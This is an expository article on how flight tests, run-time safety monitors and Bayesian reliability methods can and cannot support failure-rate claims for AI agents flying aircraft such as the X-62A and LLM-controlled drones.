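AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, its own agents fought a simulated opponent at long range. Agents from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the defence research agency DARPA, practised dogfighting (combat within sight of the opponent), also against simulated aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) adds that four developers supplied different algorithms and that each flight contained numerous test points, which are separate exercises. The programme manager reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results. Neither account defines a failure, counts the test points or gives the size of the differences.

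The DARPA programme then held the first dogfights between an agent and a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software in less than a year. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The pilots on board the X-62A could disengage the agent with a safety switch, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 flights before the dogfights, so the number of dogfight flights is unclear. The programme manager declined to say who won because the results are classified.

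The published safety result is therefore that no pilot took over. This does not show that the agent respected every limit, because the aircraft has automatic systems that can end a test point, and Kohler does not say how often they did. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* also notes that the two aircraft exchanged data throughout, so the agent did not have to find its opponent with its own sensors, which it would have to do in combat.

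In autumn 2025, students at the school tested missile-dodging agents in a project called Have Remy. Aerospace America describes about six flights with at least five agents and simulated missiles. A trial ended when the agent evaded the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. Being hit did not count as a failure, because in some scenarios no aircraft could have escaped. The testers wanted to know whether the agents would behave in the air as they had in simulation, and they mostly did. One agent surprised its crew by turning left by banking right and pushing the nose down until they floated in their seats. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* adds that the agents pulled just under 6 g, stayed above their minimum speeds and never needed a pilot to intervene.

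The HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026 replaced simulated targets with a real one. An infrared pod under the aircraft tracked a T-38 jet trainer by its heat, and the agent used the pod's data to fly into a position from which a fighter could attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 successful intercepts in eight flights, but does not define success or specify whether the agent attempted any other intercepts. The stated objective was to demonstrate that real sensor data could guide the agent. Kohler's account for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no counts.

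### What such counts could support

None of these programmes claimed a failure rate, so the limits below only illustrate what a team could have claimed at 95% confidence if it had set a pass mark beforehand, no trial had failed, and the trials had been independent tests of one unchanged agent.

| Campaign | Unit of test | Trials | Upper limit on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Flight | 12 | 22% |
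| Dogfighting programme | Flight | 21 | 13% |
| Missile evasion | Flight | 6 | 39% |
| Missile evasion | Test point | 100 | 3% |
| HAVE HEAT | Flight | 8 | 31% |
| HAVE HEAT | Intercept | 27 | 10.5% |

For HAVE HEAT, the per-intercept and per-flight limits agree if the intercepts are independent. Flights averaged 3.4 intercepts, so a 10.5% failure rate per intercept would mean at least one failure in about 31% of flights.

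However, the limit per flight needs a weaker assumption. Suppose that haze or a badly aligned pod makes every intercept fail on some days. Eight flights without a failure can't rule out that this happens on 31% of days, in which case 31% of intercepts would fail. The limit of 10.5% per intercept holds only if nothing that lasts for a whole flight affects the outcome. If the correlation between intercepts on the same flight were 0.5, the 27 intercepts would be equivalent to about 12 independent ones, and the limit would be about 22%.

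The eight flights also took place within one month and used the same aircraft, type of target and test range, so even the limit per flight applies only to similar conditions.

A count of completed intercepts can also leave out failures. If the agent had started 30 intercepts and broken off three, the count would still be 27, but the upper limit on the failure rate would be 24%.

### Flights with different software

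The campaigns depart most from the assumption that the agent stayed the same. In December 2022, 12 flights tested at least five different sets of agents, and AFRL's team updated its agents and flew them again within hours. Over the 21 flights of the dogfighting programme, engineers changed an average of almost 5,000 lines of software per flight. Lockheed Martin used a method it calls "Fly-Fix-Fly" for the missile-evasion agents.

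Suppose a team makes three flights with each of seven versions of an agent and plans to use the seventh. The first six versions never fail, but the seventh has a 50% chance of failing on each flight, so it has a one in eight chance of completing all three without a failure. If it does, the team has 21 flights without a failure and claims with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 13%. The team would make this mistake one time in eight, whereas a method with 95% confidence should make it at most one time in twenty.

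The pooled figure of 7% is a valid upper limit on the average failure probability across all the versions, weighted by how often each flew. But nobody will fly that mix of versions again. The three flights of the final version alone support an upper limit of 63%.

Earlier flights remain good evidence about unchanged parts. On the X-62A, these include the safety system that protects the crew from the agent.

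### Why the flights needed no bound

The Air Current describes this system of "safety trips", which dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says the upgrade did not change the safety trips. He calls the agents "completely unproven robots", yet every test was rated low risk, meaning it was no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

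The rating applies to the agent, safety trips and pilot together, and it would be the same whether the agent was good or bad. AFRL's team could therefore load a new agent and fly within hours without a new airworthiness problem. For the same reason, a long series of safe flights provides little evidence of how the agent would perform without the safety trips.

Testers add protection by expanding the test conditions in steps, a practice called build-up. The dogfighting agents began in simulation, where they regularly beat human pilots but had no rule against overstressing the aircraft. The developers added such rules before the first flight. In the air, the agents first faced simulated opponents. They then flew against real F-16s, starting with defensive manoeuvres, moving on to attacks and finishing with head-on encounters. For the missile-evasion tests, the best agents moved through three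 levels of increasingly realistic simulation. At the last level, the students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in flight.

After each step, the team can compare the result with its prediction while there is still a safety margin. If the aircraft behaves unexpectedly at a separation of several miles, the team can stop and find out why. Success at one step doesn't provide a failure probability for the next, because the team has not yet tried those conditions.

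A safety pilot cannot correct every mistake. At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so the pilot would hardly have time to react if the agent turned the wrong way at that distance. Tests therefore need rules for breaking off before that point. Shield AI (2025), one of the developers, mentions strict "knock-it-off" criteria for this purpose.

### A monitor that shares the controls

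In run-time assurance, a conventionally verified monitor takes control from the learned component when the aircraft approaches a limit. The X-62A's safety trips take control abruptly and end the test. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the same aircraft of Guardrails, a monitor that takes over gradually and then gives control back.

Guardrails has a backup manoeuvre, which is a level turn through 180 degrees. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began this turn now, and finds the smallest safety margin, h, along the predicted path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the backup turn:

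command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

If h is zero or less, λ (lambda) is 1 and the backup has full control. With a large margin, λ is close to zero and the pilot notices nothing. The constant β (beta) sets how early the monitor intervenes. If λ is one half at a certain margin, it is a quarter at twice that margin and an eighth at three times that margin.

The tests consisted of 14 test points in five flights during September 2024. Guardrails supervised a human pilot, whose job was to try to break the limits. The pilot pushed against a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, flew at an invisible wall, and pulled hard on the stick against a 4 g acceleration limit. The aircraft never crossed the wall or either altitude limit, but it exceeded the acceleration limit by fractions of a g in several tests because the real controls respond in a more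 complicated way than the monitor's model represents.

Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, so they evidently did not count these small excesses as failures. A stricter team could have counted them and reported a lower rate from the same flights. Even 14 clean passes would support an upper limit of only 19% on the failure rate, and the testers chose the test points deliberately instead of sampling them at random from operation.

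The main argument for Guardrails is a mathematical proof that the aircraft stays within its limits whatever the pilot commands. The proof applies to a simplified model in which the aircraft is a single point and there is no wind. The flights tested whether the real aircraft is close enough to that model, and a pilot who tries to break the limits tests this harder than a well-behaved agent would. However, a network might produce commands that no pilot would think of. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* notes that the aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing against them.

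Less evidence has been published about such monitors when a learned component is in control. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related monitor to a neural network that flew a simulated X-62A, and tuned the monitor until the violations stopped. In April 2026, alongside HAVE HEAT, the school ran a test called HAVE HOLIDAYS. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026), this test used another company's agent to evaluate updated rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator. The article reports no results.

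### The arithmetic of a monitor

Suppose a learned component fails once in 100 flight hours and its monitor misses one failure in 100,000. If the two are independent, then

rate of unprotected failures = 1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million flight hours

This equals the FAA's limit for a hazardous failure on a large aeroplane, but the component alone would not meet even the limit for a minor failure.

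At 95% confidence, the team needs about 300 failure-free hours to support the figure for the learned component. To support the figure for the monitor, the team needs to see it catch about 300,000 failures of the learned component without missing any. At one failure per 100 hours, that would take 30 million flight hours, the same as testing the whole system directly. Splitting the claim in two therefore doesn't reduce the flight hours needed if all the evidence comes from ordinary flying.

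Testing the monitor in other ways reduces the amount of flight testing needed. Engineers can feed it hundreds of thousands of bad commands in a simulator, but these must resemble the learned component's actual failures. They can also use conventional methods to verify a simple monitor, such as one that compares altitude with a minimum, because it has few states and a written requirement. However, a team that relies on development assurance is assuming the figure of one in 100,000 rather than measuring it.

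The multiplication also requires a particular kind of independence. The monitor must miss no more than one in 100,000 of the situations in which the learned component has already failed, and its record in ordinary flight is irrelevant. Suppose the altimeter reads 500 feet too high. The learned component descends too far, and a monitor that uses the same altimeter sees nothing wrong. Even a few shared causes like this dominate the result:

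| Share of the component's failures whose cause also defeats the monitor | Rate of unprotected failures |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 million hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 hours |

No realistic flight campaign could measure a share of one in 100,000, so the team has to base its argument for independence on the design, by giving the monitor its own sensors, computer and power supply. In the Guardrails flights, the same interface software supplied the monitor with the aircraft's position and speed and carried out the monitor's commands. A fault in that software could have given the monitor wrong data and disabled its response, although the older safety trips and the safety pilot still provided further protection.

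A monitor also needs something it can check, such as altitude, speed or distance from a boundary, which it can measure directly. A camera network that reports the wrong position for a runway doesn't at first break any limits on these quantities, and only a second source of position, such as satellite navigation, can reveal the error. The arithmetic also assumes that the backup manoeuvre always works. If it fails once in 1,000 uses, the overall rate can't be better than one in 100,000 hours, however good the detection is.

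### Searching for shared causes

Engineers can look for shared causes before they build anything. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, analysed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A monitor would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a boundary. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, with a safety pilot on board.

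A fault tree traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. Hobbs and colleagues instead used a method that treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The analysts list the accidents and hazards to avoid, and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They then take every command in the diagram and ask when it would be dangerous:

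- to give it
- not to give it
- to give it too early or too late
- to continue it for too long or stop it too soon

For each dangerous case, they work out how it could come about and write a requirement to prevent it.

For example, the monitor can command the wingman to turn away from the leader. Omitting this command is dangerous when the wingman is closing in. Giving it late is also dangerous, because two aircraft can be a safe distance apart while approaching too fast to avoid each other. If the turn continues for too long, it may carry the wingman across the boundary that the monitor is supposed to enforce. No component has failed in that last case, so a calculation based on failure rates would not include it.

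Hobbs and colleagues describe their work as the first use of the method on a neural-network controller with run-time assurance. The method produces hazards, common-cause scenarios and safety requirements, but no probabilities. It is useful alongside the monitor arithmetic, which works only if someone has found the shared causes. However, the analysts can list only what they think of, and the method does not measure what they have left out.

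Much of the plan's safety comes from restricting the test. The aircraft fly only by day in clear weather, between fixed altitudes, and with no other traffic nearby except a photographer's aircraft. The leader flies a manoeuvre planned in advance. In early flights the leader can be virtual, with its position supplied by a computer or a pilot in a ground simulator, so a network error cannot cause a collision.

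Have Raider, an earlier test of automatic formation flying in 2015, used a conventional controller and was more cautious with its monitor, a collision-avoidance system that only recorded when it would have acted. The safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding the other aircraft. Recording poses no risk to the crew and shows how often a monitor would interfere without cause, but provides much less evidence about how often it would miss an impending collision, because a safe test contains few situations in which the monitor should act.

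### Telling a pilot when to abort

Safety trips use limits that a computer can check instantly, but checking for some dangers, such as overloading part of the structure, may take too long in flight. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for these cases that warns a test pilot to abandon a manoeuvre. The monitor uses conformal prediction to set its warning threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of the runs that become dangerous.

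The example is an aircraft whose exact response to its controls is unknown. The pilot pushes the rudder fully one way and then fully the other, for one second each way. The run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the warning must come at least a quarter of a second before that.

Feldman and colleagues first simulated the manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft characteristics until they had 50 unsafe runs, and kept the safe runs as well. The monitor then works in three steps:

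1. It takes the last three measurements, which are a twentieth of a second apart, and predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead.
2. It compares the prediction with the stored runs and calculates a score, which is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one.
3. It warns the pilot if the score is below a threshold set from the scores of the 50 unsafe runs.

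Ten monitors, each built from a separate set of simulated runs, were tested on 500 further runs. The share of missed warnings stayed within the chosen limit, and the monitors raised fewer false alarms than most of the alternatives. One simpler alternative, which predicted the sideways acceleration and compared it directly with the acceleration limit, did at least as well. The more elaborate method is therefore worth using only where no such direct comparison is possible, and the experiment did not test such a case.

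All of this evidence comes from simulation with a simple linear model. The guarantee requires the real aircraft to be a random draw from the same range of characteristics as the simulated ones, but test teams fly a new aircraft partly because they don't know that range. The pilot must also fly the same manoeuvre as in the simulation.

The number of unsafe runs limits how low a miss rate the monitor can guarantee. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing the 1 in 100,000 from the earlier example would require 99,999 unsafe runs. A fast simulator could supply them, but the simulated range would then have to be accurate enough to support such a low miss rate.

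The warning time is also short, at a quarter of a second. That is about as fast as a person can respond to a signal they are expecting, and Pai's taxiing pilot needed three seconds. A longer warning would require predictions further ahead, which would probably be less accurate. The monitor therefore seems better suited to triggering an automatic recovery than to alerting a pilot.

### A study that computes intervals only for simulated flights

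In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) tested whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can fly small drones from plain-English instructions. The model chooses the commands, and separate software on a server checks each one before passing it to the autopilot.

The study's core is 863 scored trials in simulation. Eleven models attempted each mission five times on each of two autopilots. Ramos Silva and Burke give 95% confidence intervals for the success rates in simulation. On the real drones, 25 of the 27 scored trials passed, and they deliberately compute no interval for this result. They also do not pool real and simulated trials in any success rate.

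Simulated flights are easy to repeat under identical conditions, so they can produce a meaningful success rate. A real flight needs a charged battery, a safety pilot and a slot in the schedule, and it may break the drone. Real flights are therefore few, and the study treats each as a demonstration that something is possible.

A confidence interval is worth reporting even when real flights are scarce, because it shows how uncertain an estimate from a small sample is. The study computes intervals for groups of five simulated trials, where five successes out of five give an interval from 57% to 100%. The same formula would give a narrower interval, 77% to 98%, for 25 successes out of 27.

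The argument about identical conditions is stronger, but it also limits what the simulated intervals mean. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so five repetitions measure how consistently it completes one fixed mission, not how well it would handle the range of requests, winds and places it would meet in service. Ramos Silva and Burke also changed four scoring or protocol settings after some of the trials, and all four changes favoured the models. They disclose this and find that the largest effect on the overall failure rate was 0.3 percentage points, from counting a drone as having arrived within 20 metres instead of 15.

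Repeated attempts and possibly unscored failures weaken the evidence from the real trials more than the small number of trials does. In the main demonstration, models from five providers each flew an unfamiliar task on two drones. All ten combinations of model and drone succeeded, but this took twenty attempts, between one and four per combination, and the operator adjusted parts of the instructions during the day. If the ten additional attempts were failures, the success rate per attempt was 50%, and most of those failures would be missing from the 27 scored trials, which include only two failures. A sixth model succeeded on its fifth attempt.

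An interval computed from ten successes out of ten, or from 25 out of 27, would therefore describe a set of trials that depends partly on the results. Ramos Silva and Burke were right not to compute one, though the repeated attempts and changing instructions are a better reason than the cost of flying. For the same reason, the X-62A counts do not support claims about an agent.

Their simulated trials also show how to count evidence about a monitor, in this case a boundary check on the server. One mission is to fly 50 kilometres north, far outside the permitted area, and no drone left that area in 110 core trials. But the check is tested only when a model attempts the flight. Across the whole study, models refused in words 49 times, and the check blocked all 62 attempts that reached it. If those attempts were independent, they would support an upper limit of just under 5% on the chance that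 the check misses such a command. Counting all 110 trials would have lowered that limit to 2.7%, partly by including trials in which the model had refused.

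## Evidence from prior knowledge and service records

Before a component's first flight, a test team usually has results from test data and simulation, has seen how the developers work, and may have used similar components. The confidence bounds calculated so far do not use this knowledge. In Bayesian inference, the team describes its belief about the failure probability as a distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but the reduction may come more from the prior than from the test results.

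### Priors that seem neutral

Suppose a team wants to be 95% sure that a component fails on fewer than one trial in 1,000. It claims no special knowledge, so it looks for a neutral prior. The number of failure-free trials it needs depends on which of several neutral priors it chooses.

| Prior | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| All failure probabilities from 0 to 1 equally likely (uniform) | 2,994 |
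| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that favours values near 0 and 1 | About 1,920 |
| All orders of magnitude from one in a million to 1 equally likely | About 770 |
| All orders of magnitude from one in a billion to 1 equally likely | About 400 |

The last two rows differ only in where the range starts. The team could hardly defend that choice with evidence, yet it nearly halves the testing required. Before any testing, the prior in the last row implies a 67% chance that the component meets the limit.

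All four priors would lead to similar answers if the data contained plenty of failures, but when there are none, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object to ordinary priors for this reason in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. An assessor who has to supply a complete distribution usually picks a mathematically convenient one, whose shape adds assumptions that nobody has justified.

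Even a uniform prior can take the place of a large amount of testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider a requirement that software have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. Under the uniform prior, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without failure, the figure that Littlewood and Wright used. Salako and Muhammad then keep only three facts about that prior: the probabilities it gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that agrees with these facts, the software must handle 46,861 demands without failure. The difference of about 42,000 demands comes from the rest of the uniform prior's shape.

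### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference means updating a partly stated prior belief with test results, using the least favourable prior that fits the stated part. The approach grew out of *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

In its simplest form, the assessor makes one statement: with confidence θ (theta), the failure probability is at most e. The team then completes n independent trials without a failure and wants to claim that the failure probability is at most b, a looser limit than e. Many priors agree with the assessor's statement. To find the one that gives the claim the least support, consider the two parts of the belief separately:

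- A share θ of the belief lies at or below e, and all of it supports the claim. It gives the least support if a clean run is as unlikely as possible, which means placing it exactly at e. The probability of a clean run there is (1 − e)^n.
- The remaining 1 − θ lies above e. Any of it between e and b would also support the claim, so the least favourable prior places it all above b. It does the most damage just above b, where a clean run is most likely, with a probability of almost (1 − b)^n.

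Bayes' rule then gives

confidence that the failure probability is at most b ≥ θ(1 − e)^n / [θ(1 − e)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

The odds in favour of the claim start at θ/(1 − θ), and each clean trial multiplies them by (1 − e)/(1 − b).

Let θ be 0.9, e one in 100,000 and b one in 1,000. The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the tests have to multiply the odds by 2.11. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by about 1.00099, so the team needs 755 clean trials. A zero-failure test with no prior needs 2,995 trials.

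However, the 95% from the zero-failure test describes the method, while the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this component and is only as reliable as the assessor's prior belief.

The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for a confidence limit is not the worst for the average failure rate. An assessor who uses one in place of the other gets an optimistic answer while believing it is cautious.

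### How much depends on the stated confidence

A component that fails on one trial in 1,000 has a 47% chance of completing 755 trials without a failure, so this test hardly separates good components from bad ones. Most of the final confidence came from the prior confidence, θ.

| Prior confidence θ | Clean trials needed for 95% | Confidence after 755 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 | 19% |
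| 50% | 2,973 | 68% |
| 70% | 2,118 | 83% |
| 80% | 1,574 | 89% |
| 90% | 755 | 95% |
| 95% | 0 | 98% |

If the assessor says 90% when the evidence justifies only 70%, the team stops after about a third of the trials it needs. An assessor who starts at 95% would require no trials.

The value of e has less effect. Raising it tenfold, to one in 10,000, increases the requirement only from 755 trials to 830. But the team cannot claim a limit below e, however many trials it completes without a failure.

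Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Using a conventional analysis, the RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the requirement drops to 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, it rises to 476 million. Even 69 million miles is far more than a test campaign can cover, so the method does not overcome the 1993 limits on testing. It is more practical for modest limits like the one in the example.

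### After a failure

If the trials include a failure, the single statement about θ is no longer enough, because it is consistent with believing that a good component never fails. One failure disproves that belief, and the confidence falls to zero and stays there however many failure-free trials follow.

Zhao and colleagues therefore add a floor, the lowest failure probability possible for such a system. A car with perfect software can still have a tyre failure, for example. In the example above, suppose the floor is one in ten million. After one failure, the team then needs about 10,000 trials in total instead of 755. A component at the floor would almost never fail in so few trials, so the failure is strong evidence that this one is not at the floor. A floor should be easy to justify for neural networks, since nobody expects them to be free of faults.

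For the cars, a single fatality has a similar effect. With the limit of about 0.4 fatalities per 100 million miles that Zhao and colleagues consider, the uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles after one fatality, and the conservative method requires 3.88 billion. The conservative method therefore requires less testing when the record is clean, but it can require much more than ordinary methods after a failure.

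### When one trial resembles the next

The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Suppose a component fails on 1% of flights, ten times the limit, but its failures come in runs that last 100 flights on average, perhaps because low sun affects a particular route for a season. The component would have a 92% chance of completing 755 flights without a failure, compared with about one in 2,000 if failures occurred independently at the same rate.

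*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), by Salako and Zhao, extends conservative inference to trials that may not be independent. The assessor can include doubt about independence in the prior. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found that a long run of tests without failure can eventually reduce confidence in the software's reliability if the prior evidence is weak.

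A long run without failures can come from a reliable component, or from an unreliable one that has met the same favourable conditions throughout. If the assessor has not ruled out conditions that persist almost indefinitely, a very long run fits the second explanation slightly better than it fits a component with a small but steady failure rate. More flights in the same conditions cannot separate the two explanations, so the flights need to cover different runways, seasons and light.

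### Defending the prior confidence

A fair criticism of conservative inference is that it moves the whole difficulty into θ, which its developers agree is itself a judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that much of the uncertainty in a safety case comes from incomplete knowledge, so expert judgement will remain part of the case. Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, rejects the advice to stop making up numbers and simply invest in good design and hazard analysis.

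*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the fullest reply. Formal methods exist for turning expert opinion into probabilities, and the nuclear industry has used them where it lacked data. These methods make a judgement easier to inspect and less prone to known biases, but they are not meant to uncover a correct value. If the evidence supports several values of θ, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each and see whether the conclusion changes.

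This is a good reason to prefer the method to ordinary Bayesian priors, which contain the same sort of judgement less visibly. It does not show that any particular θ is right, and the table above shows how much the answer changes with θ.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and proved to be as good as hoped. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to past projects, eight successes out of eight would support a θ of 90%. But a success here means a failure probability of at most one in 100,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free trials per system, and few learned components have predecessors with such records.

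The argument is stronger when the belief concerns a simple safety system. Zhao and colleagues expect strong prior confidence to come mainly from conventional subsystems that can stop the vehicle safely and that engineers can verify thoroughly. The equivalent on an aircraft is run-time assurance. θ then describes the component and monitor together, and the assessor has to lower θ to allow for causes that could make both fail.

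The team must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the assessor raised θ from 70% to 90% because of thirty flights, those flights cannot also count towards the 755.

### Confidence gained in limited operation

Conventional aircraft software enters service after far fewer flights than its safety objectives would seem to require. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation. The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. In their theory, meeting more objectives gives certifiers more confidence that the software contains no faults able to cause a serious failure. If that confidence is P, and faulty software fails on each flight with probability q, then

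probability of n flights without a failure = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n

The first term does not shrink as n grows, so a finite amount of assurance can support a claim about the whole life of a fleet. The second term covers the possibility that the software is faulty. Certifiers do not know q, but Rushby and colleagues use a result by Strigini and Povyakalo to find its least favourable value after a given number of failure-free flights. The resulting risk depends on P and on how the number of future flights compares with the number already flown.

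| Confidence in fault-freeness | Risk of any failure in as many flights again | In ten times as many | In unlimited flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | At most 2.6% | At most 7.3% | At most 10% |
| 99% | At most 0.25% | At most 0.7% | At most 1% |

An aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights in service. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers at first need enough confidence to cover only perhaps the first six months of service, when the fleet is small. If no failure occurs in that time, the larger record supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet.

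They call this the first scientific account of how software certification works in practice, but present it as a hypothesis and propose asking certifiers whether it is plausible. For a neural network, an assessor would have to be confident that the failure probability is very low, rather than that the software has no faults. If that probability were one in ten million per flight, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to the risks in the table over 10,000 further flights.

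Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use the same reasoning to plan the introduction of a new system. The operator limits early use to keep the total risk acceptable, then expands use as the record of safe operation grows. The 2021 version of the paper describes the early goal as moderate but useful confidence, since stronger confidence is not achievable before extensive use.

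How quickly accident-free service should reassure an operator depends on how often a bad system would have accidents. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) supposed that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, while the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk falls to about one in seven million, because a model with a probability of one in 100 would almost certainly have had an accident by then. But if nobody knows how bad the bad models are, the risk after those 1,000 flights could still be as high as about one in 25,000, because a model that averages one accident per 1,000 flights could well have had none so far.

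Staging the introduction makes sense because assessments made before operation can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

### How late monitoring detects a problem

Suppose engineers believe that a runway detector fails on one approach in a million, but the true rate is one in 10,000. Ten aircraft each making four approaches a day would have their first failure after 250 days on average, with a 5% chance of having none in 750 days. A fleet of 500 making approaches at the same rate would have its first failure after five days on average.

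An operator with 500 aircraft finds the problem sooner than one with ten, but has more failures while investigating it. If flights continue during a 30-day investigation, the larger fleet will have about six further failures, while the smaller will probably have none. Revealing the problem takes about the same number of approaches in both cases, so a small fleet gives the operator more time to react. For a catastrophic failure, the first event in the record is the accident, so the operator has to look for less serious events with the same causes.

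A modest deterioration is harder to detect than a gross error. Suppose a component's failure rate doubles from one in 100,000 flights to two in 100,000. Over a million flights, the operator would expect ten failures at the old rate and twenty at the new one. An alarm set at sixteen failures would sound less than 5% of the time if the rate had not changed, and would detect the doubling about 84% of the time. By the end of those million flights, the fleet would have had around ten extra failures.

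### What service records leave out

All these calculations assume that someone notices and reports each failure. If crews report only half of the failures, 3,000 flights without a reported failure support a limit of one in 500 instead of one in 1,000. If nobody knows what share they report, the record does not support any definite limit.

A learned component can easily fail without anyone noticing. For example, a detector might lose the runway for two seconds on a clear day, but the pilot can still see it and the flight ends normally. Zhao and colleagues describe the same problem in road tests, where companies report how often a human driver takes over. Some takeovers are unnecessary, and some dangerous situations go unnoticed because, by luck, they cause no harm. As the automation improves, supervisors may also become less alert or trust it too much, so reported takeovers can drop faster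 than dangerous situations do.

If a monitor takes control and the aircraft lands safely, the landing does not show that the intervention was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, using a model of the system and the data recorded before the monitor took control. The operator therefore needs to record the software version, the component's inputs and the operating conditions, as well as the outcome.

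The same paper shows that missing detail can make a cautious analysis optimistic. In its example, a monitor can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and the record counts failures without giving their type. The missing types make no difference if the record contains no failures. But after one failure in roughly 900 billion decisions, an analysis that ignored the type required about a thousandth as many further failure-free decisions as one that included it. A good monitor might almost never make one particular kind of error, so a single error of that kind is strong evidence against it. If the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest resulting confidence.

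### What survives retraining

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Zhao and colleagues look for a way to keep part of the evidence from earlier versions. They build on work by Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao about replacing a system with one thought to be better. That work used operating evidence from the new system only.

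Their assessor states θ for the old version and adds a second figure, φ (phi), the confidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version had the 90% prior confidence of the earlier example and completed its 755 clean trials. The team wants the same claim, a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, for the new version. By their formula, with the floor close to zero, it needs the following:

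| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Clean trials of the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 206 |
| 90% | 1,270 |
| 80% | 1,929 |

The old evidence quickly loses its value as doubt about the update grows. With a φ of 90%, the new version needs more trials than the old one did. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the assessor made a direct statement about the old version's reliability but only a relative one about the new version's. If the assessor can directly justify 90% confidence in the new version, that version needs only 755 trials, without using the old record.

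More evidence about the old version helps only up to a point. With φ at 90%, increasing the old version's clean trials from 755 to 10,000 reduces the new version's requirement from 1,270 to 975, but increasing them to 100,000 raises the requirement to 1,883. Such a long clean run suggests that the old version was almost perfect, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

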